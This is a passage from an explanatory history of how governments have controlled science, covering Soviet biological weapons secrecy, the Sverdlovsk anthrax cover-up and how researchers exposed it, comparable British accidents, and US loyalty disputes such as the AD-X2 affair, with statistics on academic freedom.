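The Soviet government approved the expansion at about the time it signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972. The convention bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons but allows research for protection and other peaceful purposes. It does not provide for inspectors to check whether a laboratory's work is allowed.

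Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, which appeared to be a civilian organisation for making medicines, but its research institutes followed the Defence Ministry's directions. Many of their employees did not know the purpose of their work, so they could hardly have objected to it or told anyone that it broke a treaty.

### Asilomar and the Soviet rules

In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar, California, to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA. Scientists had voluntarily paused some of the most worrying experiments the year before, for fear of accidentally making a harmless bacterium dangerous. The participants agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated risk. The organisers had left biological weapons off the agenda.

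Soviet molecular biologists took part in the Asilomar meeting, and the Soviet Union later adopted its own safety rules for recombinant DNA. Its open laboratories therefore took part in one of the best-known attempts by scientists to regulate themselves. Four months after Asilomar, the Soviet representative told a United Nations disarmament conference that his country had never had an offensive biological weapons programme.

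The Soviet delegates may have been sincere. Some may have known nothing about Biopreparat, and a researcher could reasonably want safe laboratories whatever the military was doing. But the Asilomar approach depended on scientists describing their experiments so that others could judge the risk. Nobody outside the secret laboratories could judge the risk of Biopreparat's work, whose purpose was to make dangerous organisms. There is no public record of how far Biopreparat followed the civilian rules.

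### Smallpox at Aralsk

The Soviet military tested biological weapons in the open air on Vozrozhdeniye Island in the Aral Sea. The island's isolation was supposed to protect the public and keep the tests secret. In the early 1970s, smallpox virus escaped during a test and infected a scientist on a research ship. The ship returned to its home port, Aralsk, and the disease spread to people there.

Sources disagree about when this happened and how many people died. In a 2016 paper, Zilinskas dated the outbreak to 1972 and wrote that the scientist infected 11 others, 5 of whom died. His 2006 article had dated it to 1971. A 2002 study he edited with Jonathan Tucker also gives 1971, and counts 10 cases and 3 deaths. The 2002 figures are probably better, because the study drew on the official Soviet report of the outbreak.

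Once doctors recognised the disease, they controlled it well by isolating patients and their contacts and vaccinating tens of thousands of people. Zilinskas cites the outbreak as an example of how quickly the Soviet authorities could stop an epidemic. But the government did not report the outbreak to the World Health Organization, which was then leading a campaign to eradicate smallpox.

Secrecy probably made the outbreak more likely as well as hiding it. The military relied on distance to contain the virus, so it needed to keep ships away, but an explicit warning would have drawn attention to the test site. The Soviet Union had eliminated smallpox in the 1930s, so a local doctor who did not know about the test had little reason to suspect the disease in a patient with a fever and a rash.

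### Which duties held?

The Soviet Union was better at stopping outbreaks than at preventing escapes. Health officials contained the plague in Moscow and the smallpox in Aralsk after only a few deaths. But the microbe had already escaped in both cases, from a laboratory in the first and a test site in the second. Officials might have had much less time to respond if the disease had been more contagious or the port busier.

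Protection for workers in the anti-plague system improved considerably, with far better training and equipment by the 1960s than in the 1920s. The weapons laboratories are harder to judge. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who moved to the United States in 1992, described the death of Nikolai Ustinov, a researcher at the organisation's virology institute. Ustinov died in 1988 after accidentally pricking himself while working with Marburg virus, which causes a severe haemorrhagic fever. Few other deaths are publicly known, but secret laboratories could also keep their accidents secret, so the small number is poor evidence that the work was safe.

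The Soviet authorities failed almost completely in their duty to tell the public. They hid the plague case, the cholera outbreaks and the smallpox at Aralsk, and later the 1979 anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk. This failure also weakened the other two protections, because doctors could not prepare for diseases the government did not acknowledge and laboratories could not learn from unreported accidents.

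Weapons work explains only part of this. The government was hiding plague and cholera long before Biopreparat existed, and the Ashkhabad officials seem to have feared criticism from Moscow. The Soviet Union would still have had a serious biosafety problem if it had given up biological weapons but kept the 1938 rule.

### How much rests on defectors?

Vladimir Pasechnik, a Biopreparat institute director, defected to Britain in 1989 and gave Western governments their first detailed inside account of the programme. Other scientists later left the country or published memoirs in Russia. Milton Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed about a dozen former members of the programme for their 2012 history of it, but warned that large gaps remained. The official archives are closed, and Russian law forbids revealing the programme's secrets.

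Evidence beyond these witnesses also supports the main claim. In April 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged that the programme had broken the convention for some 20 years, although Russian officials later resumed denying it. In 1987 the Soviet government named four anti-plague institutes and one station in a declaration to the United Nations about its biological defence research. The declaration confirms that the anti-plague system worked on defence, but not that it also contributed to weapons.

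The details are less certain. Biopreparat's employees could describe their own laboratories, but even its managers were not cleared to know how the country's leaders made their decisions. Pasechnik, for example, never read Ovchinnikov's letter to the Party and knew its contents only from friends in the Academy. Former anti-plague scientists had good reason to be proud of their service and may have remembered its successes more readily than its accidents.

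The largest gap in the evidence concerns the Defence Ministry, which ran the most important laboratories and the test site in the Aral Sea. When Zilinskas wrote in 2006, nobody from the ministry had spoken truthfully about its biological weapons work, so outsiders could not say how many of its staff it had infected.

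## How was the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak hidden, and how did the truth come out?

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city of 1.2 million people in the Urals, and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and several eminent Western scientists found its account convincing until the early 1990s. Tissue that two local pathologists had kept, together with a map of where the victims had been on a single day, finally disproved that account.

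Anthrax is mainly a disease of grazing animals. The bacteria form tough spores that can survive in soil for many years. People usually catch anthrax through the skin, by handling infected animals, and these infections often heal. Infections from eating contaminated meat or breathing in spores are rarer and far more often fatal. Patients don't normally infect one another.

### The leak and the emergency

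The laboratory was in Compound 19, a closed military base in the south of the city. An army base called Compound 32 lay to its south, followed by a neighbourhood of small houses and then a ceramics factory. The first victims fell ill on 4 April. Doctors did not have laboratory confirmation of anthrax until 11 April, and the next day the city began sending most suspected cases to Hospital No. 40.

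*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) describes an energetic public health response. Medical teams visited patients' homes, gave antibiotics to their families and disinfected kitchens. Fire brigades washed buildings and trees, and police shot stray dogs. From mid-April, clinics offered a vaccine to 59,000 adults in the worst-affected district, and about 80 per cent of them had at least one dose.

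Posters and newspapers warned people only about sick animals and uninspected meat. Officials seized the meat at checkpoints and burned it. Senior officers knew about the accident but did not tell city officials, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026).

People may have died because of this silence. People who breathe in spores can stay well for weeks, so doctors had time to protect them with antibiotics. Medical teams gave antibiotics to the families of people already ill. But if a welder had breathed in spores at the ceramics factory, his workmates were in more danger than his family at home. In the case list that Meselson and colleagues later compiled, at least 23 of the 66 dead first fell ill on or after 13 April, when the laboratory had already identified the disease. Nobody can say how many of them an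 honest warning would have saved, and the vaccination campaign did at least cover the right district.

### How the cover-up worked

The KGB, the Soviet security police, confiscated the hospital and public health records. Foreigners also needed special permission to enter Sverdlovsk, so outsiders could not read the files or question the doctors.

Rumours still reached the West within months. In January 1980 a Russian émigré magazine in Frankfurt reported that an explosion at a military site had released a cloud of bacteria and killed about a thousand people. The United States asked for an explanation in March, and the Soviet government answered that people had eaten meat from animals with anthrax. Two prominent Moscow doctors published this account in a medical journal that May. In September a legal magazine reported that two people had been convicted of selling meat from sick animals.

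The Soviet account became more detailed over time. In *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson (1988) summarises the version that Soviet doctors gave him. They attributed the outbreak to a 29-ton batch of bone meal, an animal feed, from a processing plant outside the city. They said the plant's workers had not recorded how long they sterilised it, and had moved raw and sterilised material in the same wheelbarrows. Farmers fed the bone meal to their animals, and some sold meat from those that fell ill. The doctors counted 96 patients, 79 with intestinal anthrax and 17 with the skin form. Sixty-four had died, all from the intestinal form.

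Much of the official account was true. The disease was anthrax, animals south of the city had died of it, and the reported death toll was nearly right. The doctors' photographs of bleeding in the victims' intestines were also genuine. The cover-up relied on one central falsehood, the diagnosis of intestinal anthrax, which hid how people had become infected.

### Why did Western scientists believe it?

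Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist at Harvard, had long campaigned against biological weapons. In 1980 the CIA asked him to examine its evidence, and he doubted its conclusion that the laboratory was to blame. In August 1986 he went to Moscow to question four doctors who had dealt with the outbreak, including Pyotr Burgasov, the deputy health minister who had overseen the response. In April 1988 Burgasov and two colleagues presented their case to more than 200 scientists and arms-control specialists in Washington, Baltimore and Cambridge, Massachusetts.

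Meselson called their account "plausible and consistent with what is known" about earlier outbreaks. He had several good reasons:

- Anthrax was common in the region's livestock, with 35 recorded outbreaks between 1956 and 1968. In 1927 contaminated sausage had apparently killed 27 people in another Russian city.
- Doctors could not reliably tell inhaled anthrax from the intestinal form by its symptoms.
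- New cases had appeared for about six weeks. Experts then believed that inhaled anthrax made people ill within two to six days, so a single cloud seemed unable to explain the later cases. People could have eaten bad meat at any time.
- An American scientist who was working in Sverdlovsk that April had noticed nothing unusual.

The American government had also damaged its own credibility. It had accused the Soviet Union's allies of attacking people in South-East Asia with a poison called "yellow rain", and Meselson had helped to show that the evidence was poor. Its account of Sverdlovsk also contained errors, such as the claim that military doctors had taken over the hospital. Wampler and Blanton (2001) recount in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* that even the government's analysts could not explain the late deaths with inhalation alone. The analysts supposed that some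 people had breathed in the spores and others had later eaten contaminated meat.

Sceptics could have pressed harder on weak points in the Soviet account. For instance, almost no children had fallen ill, although families share meals. The doctors replied that families saved their meat for whoever did the heaviest work, and that schools served only inspected meat. A CIA report of May 1988 treated the similar explanation for the high number of male victims as part of a continuing deception.

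Meselson asked for more evidence, and he had been trying to visit Sverdlovsk since 1983. He could not check the Soviet explanation against the records, because the KGB had them. Instead, he tested whether it fitted what scientists knew about anthrax, but a false story by competent doctors could easily pass that test. In 1989 he told a US Senate hearing that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation.

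### The pathologists' evidence

Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, two Sverdlovsk pathologists who took part in the autopsies in 1979, kept preserved organs, tissue samples and notes from 42 victims through the years when the official story went unchallenged at home. Hospital files were fairly easy to seize, but pathologists routinely store specimens, and only someone with their training could have recognised what the samples showed.

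Soviet censorship was loosening by 1990, and the press began to print interviews with local doctors who doubted the meat story. Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979, became president of Russia in 1991. In May 1992 a newspaper quoted him as saying the KGB had admitted that "our military developments were the cause". He gave no details, and the general in charge of Russia's biological defence continued to express doubt.

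Meselson's team finally reached the city in June 1992, at the invitation of the local university. *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* (Meselson, 1993) reports that the team found documents that had escaped confiscation. Before the visit, Abramova and Grinberg had concluded that the victims inhaled the spores and had submitted papers on this to a Russian journal. Two members of the team re-examined the tissue with them.

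Their joint paper, *Pathology of inhalational anthrax in 42 cases from the Sverdlovsk outbreak* (1993), explains how the intestinal photographs had misled people. Infection from inhaled spores first damages the lymph nodes in the chest, which drain the lungs, while infection from eaten spores should first damage the nodes that drain the intestines. All 42 victims had bleeding in the chest nodes, but only nine had inflamed nodes around the intestines. Thirty-nine also had bleeding in the digestive tract, but the pattern suggested that the bacteria had reached it through the blood.

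Olga Yampolskaya, one of the paper's four authors, had treated patients in Sverdlovsk and taken part in the 1986 Moscow talks. She had helped to present the official account that the paper disproved.

### Mapping the victims against the wind

The tissue showed that people had inhaled the spores but not where the spores came from. To find out, the team compared the victims' movements with the weather. Meat would have caused cases scattered among the households that bought it, whereas a cloud would have caused cases in a line downwind of its source.

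The researchers began with a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had compiled from KGB records to compensate families. They checked it against gravestones, hospital lists and the pathologists' notes. The sociologist Jeanne Guillemin led interviews about 43 of the dead and nine survivors, asking where each person had lived, worked and spent the days before falling ill. The team ended up with 77 cases, 66 of them fatal.

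The team knew both the home and the workplace of 66 of these 77 people. It mapped most of them at their daytime location, and 57 fell within a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three more lived in the strip but worked elsewhere, and mapping them at home raised the total to 60. Including these three favoured the team's conclusion, but the pattern is just as clear without them. About a dozen of the victims lived outside the strip but worked inside it.

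Five army reservists who neither lived nor worked in the area made it possible to date the leak. They had attended daytime classes at Compound 32 that began on Monday 2 April, as one man's diary confirmed. Records from the city's airport showed that the wind blew along the strip for most of that day, but not again before the first people fell ill two days later, and only rarely during the rest of the month.

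Livestock had also died in six villages along the same line, as far as 50 kilometres away. Burgasov himself gave the team documents about these deaths, which had once been used to support the meat story. Plotted on the map, the deaths extended the known path of the cloud.

Experiments on monkeys, some from the 1950s, also helped explain the late cases. They had shown that spores can survive in the lungs for many weeks before causing illness. If all the victims in Sverdlovsk inhaled spores on 2 April, the slowest fatal case took 43 days to develop.

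The study had some gaps. The interviews took place at least 13 years after the outbreak, the airport that recorded the wind was 10 kilometres from the factory, and the team did not interview anyone in Compound 19. The team also could not explain why no victim on its list was under 24. But the evidence from the tissue, the map, the wind and the dead animals is largely independent, and all of it points to the laboratory.

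### How many people died?

Published death tolls range from 64 to about a thousand.

| Source of the count | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Émigré magazine, 1980 | Not known | About 1,000 |
| Soviet doctors, 1988 | 96 | 64 |
| Russian government's compensation list, 1992 | Not known | 68 |
| Meselson and colleagues, 1994 | 77 documented | 66 |
| Witnesses cited by Dhawan and colleagues | Not known | About 105 |
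| Analysis cited in *The sepsis model* | About 250 | 100 |

The best-supported death toll is 66. It leaves out three people on the government's list whose tissue did not confirm anthrax, and adds one unidentified man. The list came from the KGB, which had a motive to shorten it, but other records mostly match it. The cemetery section for anthrax victims held 66 markers. Of these, 61 carried names on the list, and the other five were illegible or had lost their nameplates.

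A thousand deaths would have left many more traces. A toll of around 100 is harder to rule out, since some victims may have died undiagnosed or been buried elsewhere. *The sepsis model*, a review of how inhaled anthrax kills, cites 100 or so as an estimate from the available data. The number of survivors is much less certain than the number of deaths, because the researchers had no complete list of survivors.

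### What caused the release?

The best-known explanation for the leak comes from Ken Alibek, a former Biopreparat official. In his account, a worker at Compound 19 removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent, and nobody recorded that it needed replacing. The next shift started the machinery, which ran for several hours before anyone noticed the filter was missing.

Alibek's story of a mistake at a change of shift is plausible but unconfirmed, though many later writers repeat it as fact. He did not work at Compound 19, which belonged to the Defence Ministry, and was reporting what others had told him. He also dated the accident to the last Friday in March, three days before the reservists arrived. Some fault in the filtration is likely, since Sahl, Pearson and colleagues (2016), in *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens*, cite both Alibek and a later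 history of the Soviet programme for a failure of the air filters during maintenance. Meselson and colleagues wrote in 1994 that the cause was not yet known.

Experts also disagreed about how much anthrax escaped. Meselson's team estimated between a few milligrams and nearly a gram. American intelligence had suggested as much as 10 kilograms, and a veteran of the old US weapons programme said he and other experts had "hooted" at the lower figure. The amount mattered because a very small leak could have come from vaccine research, which the Biological Weapons Convention allows. Alibek and other former insiders later said the site produced anthrax for weapons, and their testimony is stronger evidence of its purpose than either estimate.

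*PCR analysis of tissue samples from the 1979 Sverdlovsk anthrax victims* (Jackson, Hugh-Jones and colleagues, 1998) found anthrax genes in tissue from 11 victims and signs of at least four types of strain. A Russian general, Valentin Yevstigneyev, told a newspaper that year that four strains could not have come from one explosion. He also said that nobody on the military base had fallen ill, but the government's own list of the dead included five residents of Compound 19.

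His argument about strains would also count against a single batch of bone meal, and later work weakened it further. In *Single Nucleotide Polymorphism Typing of Bacillus anthracis from Sverdlovsk Tissue* (2008), Okinaka, Henrie and colleagues concluded that one strain had been dominant. Sahl and colleagues then reconstructed most of the genome from the tissue of two victims. The genome resembled those of strains found in nature and showed no sign of genetic engineering or drug resistance, though they could not exclude a mixture in other victims. An ordinary strain could have come from a cow or a laboratory, so the case against Compound 19 still rests mainly on the map and the autopsies.

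### Was dictatorship or secrecy to blame?

The cover-up could have happened because the Soviet Union was a dictatorship or because Compound 19 was a secret weapons site, and Sverdlovsk alone cannot show which mattered more. Two British accidents and the Soviet cholera outbreaks of the 1960s and 1970s help to distinguish the effects of dictatorship from those of weapons secrecy.

| | Secret military work | Civilian research or public health |
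|---|---|---|
| Dictatorship | Sverdlovsk, 1979: officials gave a false cause, which scientists disproved in 1993–94 | Soviet cholera, 1960s–70s: officials hid the outbreaks |
| Democracy | Windscale, 1957: officials admitted the accident but withheld the full report for 30 years | Birmingham, 1978: officials announced the case, and the findings came out within months |

In October 1957 a reactor caught fire at Windscale, in north-west England, where Britain made plutonium for nuclear weapons. The fire released radioactive iodine, which settles on grass and gets into cows' milk. Officials at first played down the danger, but within days they banned the sale of milk from nearby farms and soon extended the ban to about 500 square kilometres.

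Sir William Penney, who had led the development of Britain's atomic bomb, investigated and reported within weeks. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan published only a summary because he was trying to persuade the United States to share nuclear weapons secrets again and feared that the full report would shake American confidence in Britain. The public could not read the full report until 1988.

At Windscale, a democratic government also hid the findings about an accident at a weapons site, and for about twice as long as the truth about Sverdlovsk stayed hidden, but it warned people about the real danger. This difference may come partly from the hazards. Contaminated milk remained dangerous for weeks, and officials could not keep it off the market without telling farmers why. The anthrax cloud had passed before anyone fell ill, so Soviet officials could treat patients and vaccinate the district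 without naming the source. Windscale shows that democracy does not guarantee an honest account of secret work, but it does not show how a British government would have handled a release like the one at Sverdlovsk.

The Birmingham case involved no military secrets. In August 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, caught smallpox. She worked above a laboratory that studied the virus, and the World Health Organization had already raised concerns about the laboratory's safety. Doctors took nearly two weeks to recognise the disease, but the authorities then announced it, informed the World Health Organization and traced hundreds of contacts. Parker died in September, and her mother caught the disease but survived. Henry Bedson, the head of the laboratory, took his own life during the crisis.

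A government inquiry concluded that the virus had come from Bedson's laboratory, probably through the air ducts. The government wanted to delay publication while safety officials prosecuted the university, but a trade union published the report in January 1979. That autumn the university's experts disputed the air-duct theory in court, and the magistrates acquitted the university. Openness did not prevent the accident or establish how the virus reached Parker, which is still uncertain, but both sides could examine the evidence in public.

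Birmingham is more useful to compare with Windscale than with Sverdlovsk, which differed in both government and type of work. Birmingham and Windscale happened in the same democracy, and the inquiry's findings came out far sooner for Birmingham, where the work was not secret. The comparison is imperfect because Britain had passed a stronger workplace safety law by 1978, and because doctors can hardly trace smallpox contacts without telling them about the disease.

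Military secrecy is probably enough to explain why the cause of the Sverdlovsk leak stayed hidden, since Britain also suppressed the Windscale report. But Soviet officials also hid cholera outbreaks, which involved no military secret, and this suggests that dictatorship had an effect of its own. Dictatorship also better explains how the government could maintain a false explanation for over a decade. Abramova and Grinberg had to wait for the political system to change before they could publish their report, while in Britain a union could publish one that ministers wanted to hold back.

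## Does the pattern hold beyond Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union?

Other governments have also taken control of scientists and their institutions, often without promoting a rival theory like Lysenko's. Scientists have sometimes resisted successfully. In 1953 a US cabinet member tried to remove a laboratory director, but American scientists saved the director's job. They succeeded because they had organisations, allies and jobs that the cabinet member did not control. Statistical studies find that freer countries produce more research, but their results differ on whether research soon suffers when a country becomes less free.

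### Control without a rival theory

During the Second World War, Japan's leaders wanted science to serve the nation, but they had no doctrine about nature to impose on it. Gordin and colleagues found nothing there comparable to Deutsche Physik or Lysenkoism. Officials called for a "Japanese" path of technological development, by which they mainly meant making weapons with limited raw materials. The army supported biological weapons for a time, partly because it could mass-produce them with few resources.

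The doctors of Unit 731, the Japanese army's biological weapons unit in occupied Manchuria, killed prisoners in experiments. Like the German camp doctors, they worked within ordinary medical science but abandoned the safety norm that protects experimental subjects.

In China's Cultural Revolution of 1966–76, Mao Zedong and his supporters set the radical Red Guards against intellectuals and officials. Rebels took over scientific institutions, stopped almost all research and killed dozens of prominent scientists. Most universities admitted no students from 1966 until about 1971. They then admitted peasants, workers and soldiers chosen on political criteria, many of whom later needed retraining to reach university level.

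The radicals attacked Einstein's relativity as capitalist and idealist but offered almost nothing in its place. The closest thing to a Maoist theory of physics came just before the Cultural Revolution. In 1964 Mao told a group of philosophers that matter is infinitely divisible, and physicists in Beijing then developed a model in which protons and neutrons contain smaller particles called "stratons". The model was compatible with the Western theory of quarks, and Gordin and colleagues think that Mao's philosophy served mainly to protect the physicists. But some of them soon came under attack and could not present the model to foreign scientists, although many of the group had helped build China's hydrogen bomb.

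China followed most of the four-step pattern. It purged, recruited and trained scientists but produced hardly any ideologically correct science. Looking only for false theories would miss most of the damage in both countries.

A government can also take over research institutes without arresting anyone. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's government took control of the Academy of Sciences' research budget and withheld part of it. In July 2019 parliament passed a law moving the Academy's institutes into a new research network. The government and the Academy each chose half of the network's governing board, apart from the chair, whom they nominated jointly and the prime minister appointed. The government said it wanted research to be more useful to the economy. Researchers protested in the streets, but the law took effect that September.

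The Hungarian government gained control over money and rules, while the scientists mostly kept their jobs and the Academy kept its famous members. In this respect the change resembles the Soviet Academy's enlargement in 1929 more than a purge. An institute that displeased a minister could no longer rely on the Academy to protect it, though this does not show that officials interfered with any particular finding.

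### Loyalty tests in the United States

The US National Academy of Sciences faced much milder pressure than its German and Soviet counterparts. It had about 400 members, advised the government and ran no large research institutes. In the early Cold War, officials and members of Congress searched for Communists among American scientists. They never asked the Academy to expel anyone, but its leaders still avoided confrontation.

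In 1948 the House Un-American Activities Committee, which investigated suspected Communists, attacked Edward Condon, the physicist who directed the government's measurement laboratory, the National Bureau of Standards. Many members of the National Academy of Sciences wanted it to defend Condon strongly. The Academy's president, A. N. Richards, doubted that its charter allowed it to give advice unasked, and he feared offending the House committee. Vannevar Bush, who had led American military research during the Second World War, worked to weaken the protest. The Academy expressed "grave concern" and set up a committee on civil liberties, which produced a short, vague statement that the White House filed away.

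The Academy did eventually refuse to cooperate, in a dispute over research fellowships. The Atomic Energy Commission, which oversaw nuclear research, paid for the fellowships, and the Academy's research council helped run them. In 1948 they decided not to investigate the politics of fellows whose work was not secret. The next year the press reported that a Communist had won a fellowship. The Academy and the Commission agreed to require a loyalty oath, but Congress went further and required the FBI to investigate every applicant.

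The Academy withdrew from the long-term running of the programme only then, under pressure from its members. Groups of universities took it over on the terms Congress had set, which shows that refusing a demand achieves little if someone else will carry it out.

Scientists had more success with the National Science Foundation, which Congress created in 1950 to pay for basic research. The Academy and the Federation of American Scientists persuaded Congress to drop FBI checks on applicants for unclassified research, though they had to accept a loyalty oath.

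In 1955 the Eisenhower administration asked the National Academy of Sciences to study loyalty tests for unclassified research. An early draft of the Academy's report condemned the "insidious identification" of conformity with loyalty, but the Academy cut this criticism before publication. The government ended the tests in 1956, as it had already hoped to do. The Academy's caution was a mild form of self-coordination. It had chosen leaders with good connections in Washington, who kept fairly quiet about the search for Communists to preserve their influence on other matters.

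The victims lost jobs, passports and security clearances, but few American scientists suffered state violence for their scientific beliefs. Gordin and colleagues also found very few clear attempts to change the content of American science. Condon resigned as director of the Bureau in 1951 after years of harassment. His successor, Allen Astin, soon faced a political fight too.

### The battery additive affair

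Car batteries often failed because hard crystals of lead sulphate built up on their plates. Small firms sold powders, usually cheap salts such as Epsom salt, that supposedly cured the problem. The Bureau had tested these powders since the early 1920s and first condemned them in 1925. In the late 1940s a Californian entrepreneur, Jess Ritchie, began selling one called AD-X2, which turned out to contain two of the same salts.

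Martin (2025) recounts in *Political currents* that Ritchie was more persistent and better connected than earlier sellers. He hired Merle Randall, a respected retired chemist, as a consultant and collected testimonials from satisfied customers. The Bureau tested AD-X2 repeatedly, once together with Ritchie, and found no effect.

Its scientists had a good explanation for why customers were satisfied. The instructions told users to clean the battery's terminals, top up its fluid and charge it slowly, which can revive a weak battery without any powder. Without a similar battery that got the same care but no powder, customers' testimonials were little better evidence than the farmers' questionnaires that Lysenko had used to promote vernalization.

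In February 1953 the Post Office relied on the Bureau's tests to issue a fraud order, which stopped Ritchie's company from doing business by mail. Dwight Eisenhower had just become president, and his commerce secretary, Sinclair Weeks, now oversaw the Bureau. Weeks had chaired the board of a company that used AD-X2 and liked it. He got the Post Office to suspend its order. In late March one of his assistant secretaries asked Astin, whom Weeks had never met, to resign. Weeks complained that the Bureau had not been objective enough and had ignored "the play of the market place".

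When the news broke on 31 March, a former president of the American Physical Society telephoned the current one, Enrico Fermi, and asked him to explore a response. Scientific societies began to coordinate their protests, and many people sent letters and telegrams to Weeks and Eisenhower. Scores of the Bureau's technical staff threatened to resign. The Bureau's visiting committee, a group of outside experts established by Congress to oversee it, appealed to Weeks in private. On 17 April Weeks announced that Astin could stay while the National Academy of Sciences reviewed the Bureau's work.

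Astin had a harder time in June before the Senate's small business committee. He argued that laboratory tests were more practical because researchers could measure more accurately and keep other conditions the same. Edward Thye, the chairman, preferred the judgement of people who had used AD-X2 at work, and he kept telling Astin that loyal buyers "can't be all fools". Astin refused to speculate about why they liked it. The committee concluded that nobody had settled whether AD-X2 worked.

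In October the Academy's reports supported the Bureau's tests and conduct, and Weeks agreed to keep Astin, who remained director until he retired in 1969. But at about the same time the Post Office cancelled the fraud order, saying it could not prove that Ritchie meant to deceive anyone and citing the senators' view that the scientific question was still open. Scientists had protected Astin but could not make the government act on the test results.

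### Why did the protest work?

Martin argues that scientists won through organisation rather than the strength of their evidence, which never convinced the sceptical senators. Several features of the American system made that organisation possible. The scientific societies did not depend on Weeks for their money or leaders, and they had their own publications, including *Physics Today*, which printed an editorial against him in June. The staff who threatened to resign could hope to find work with other employers. In Stalin's Soviet Union, so many employees threatening to resign would probably have looked like a conspiracy.

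Weeks also had to deal with bodies he did not control, including the visiting committee, the Senate and the Academy. The Academy helped Astin more than it had helped Condon, partly because this time the government had asked for its opinion on a technical question.

Astin's character also helped. He was reserved and kept to technical matters, unlike Condon, who had been an outspoken liberal. After two days of testimony, Thye still doubted the Bureau's conclusions but told Astin he would like to have him as a friend. Some members of the visiting committee had wanted a different director and considered using the dispute to get one, but they defended Astin once they saw that the Bureau's independence was at stake.

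Finally, the government had little to lose by keeping Astin, because AD-X2 was a minor product and his staying did not threaten national security or Eisenhower's programme. Scientists protested even more strongly in 1954, when the Atomic Energy Commission revoked the security clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. The Commission did not reverse its decision. Scientific groups had predicted a mass departure from the weapons laboratories, but few people left.

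| Dispute | What scientists did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Condon, 1948 | The Academy issued a mild statement | Condon stayed at first but left in 1951 |
| Atomic energy fellowships, 1949 | The Academy withdrew after Congress had acted | Universities ran the fellowships with FBI checks |
| Removal of Astin, 1953 | Societies, staff and advisers protested within weeks | Astin kept his post, but Ritchie could trade by mail again |
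| Oppenheimer's clearance, 1954 | Many protested, but few resigned | Oppenheimer did not get his clearance back |

Speed probably helped Astin's supporters, who acted before Weeks had installed a replacement, but the subject of the dispute seems to have mattered more. Scientists won when they defended an ordinary technical test and mostly lost when the government could accuse them of disloyalty. The Bureau is now the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the US government's AI testing institute. That institute's work involves both technical tests and subjects on which the government could accuse scientists of disloyalty.

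### What do the statistics show?

Historians can study only a few such cases in depth. Economists and sociologists have looked for a broader pattern using the Academic Freedom Index, which scores countries from 0 to 1. More than 2,000 experts, most of them academics, rate how free scholars are to research, teach, exchange findings and criticise the government, and how much universities govern themselves.

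The largest study, *Academic freedom and innovation* (Audretsch, Fisch and colleagues, 2024), compared the academic freedom index with patents in 157 countries from 1900 to 2015, controlling for lasting differences between countries and for worldwide changes from year to year. A rise of one standard deviation in academic freedom, about a third of the gap between the least and most free countries in the data, was associated with 41 per cent more patent applications two years later. It was also associated with 29 per cent more citations of a country's patents five years later, even after controlling for the number of patents.

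These figures do not prove that scientific freedom causes innovation. A government may give scientists more freedom because they are already productive, as Soviet leaders did with nuclear physicists. A third factor, such as general political freedom, could also increase both scientific freedom and innovation.

To deal with reverse causation, Audretsch and colleagues replaced each country's academic freedom score with a prediction based on its score at least five years earlier. They also predicted academic freedom from earlier levels of democracy, which helps only if democracy affects innovation solely through academic freedom. The estimates then ranged from 37 to 61 per cent for patents and from 54 to 216 per cent for citations. The range for citations is so wide that some of the predictions probably reflect other effects of democracy. Audretsch and colleagues note that other studies disagree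 about whether democracy affects innovation directly.

The patent records are another weakness. Many countries have none for the early decades, and the main analysis counts these gaps as zero patents. Using only the years after 1980 lowers the basic estimate for patent applications slightly, to 36 per cent, but halves the estimate for citations, to about 15 per cent.

Research papers reflect most scientists' work more closely than patents do. In *Science at risk?*, Fernandez, Chykina and Lin (2024) examined 17 wealthy countries from 1981 to 2007 and found that more academic freedom was associated with more scientific publications, and with better ones as measured by journal rankings, after controlling for national wealth and research spending. Social Science Space (2025) describes a similar result for universities' freedom to govern themselves.

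Lott and Bornmann (2026) give the main reason for caution in *Is research performance related to academic freedom?* They wondered whether China, whose publications grew rapidly under tight political control, was an exception. They separated differences between countries from changes within the same country. Freer countries performed much better, with an effect size of 1.80. When a country became more or less free, the effect on its yearly performance was only 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero.

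So some of the advantage of free countries may come from older universities, greater wealth or other lasting strengths. But a yearly comparison could also miss slow damage, like the damage that followed the German dismissals of 1933. Paper counts can also hide a loss of quality. *The 1979 Iranian Revolution and the Lost Decade of Science* (2025) reports that Iran's research output grew sharply after 2000 while its influence lagged behind.

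Together, the studies make it likely that academic freedom helps research in the long run, but the 41 per cent figure is too uncertain to use as a forecast. They also provide little evidence about safety, because patents and publications do not show whether a laboratory reports its accidents.

The 2026 Academic Freedom Index finds that academic freedom declined substantially in 50 countries between 2015 and 2025 and improved in only 9. Experts' scores for the self-government of American universities fell especially fast, from 3.3 in 2019 to 1.7 in 2025 on a scale from 0 to 4, according to Scientific American. The index attributes the first part of this fall mainly to state governments and the steepest part to federal action in 2025. It describes the declines in Hungary, India and Türkiye as more gradual.

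Some critics argue that self-governing universities can themselves silence dissent, especially from conservatives. The index's researchers reply that countries with more self-governing universities also tend to have freer scholars, with a correlation of 0.91. This answers only part of the objection, because the same kind of expert rates both measures and may not notice pressure on colleagues with unpopular views.

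The historical cases are also a biased sample. Scholars have written far more about Deutsche Physik and Lysenkoism than about less dramatic kinds of political control, and a government that quietly stops a study may leave no record. The AD-X2 affair is famous partly because the scientists won. Nearly all the governments in Gordin and colleagues' comparison were also fighting a war or preparing for one, so it is hard to tell how much of their behaviour came from ideology and how much from military need.

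### When is it fair to call something Lysenkoism?

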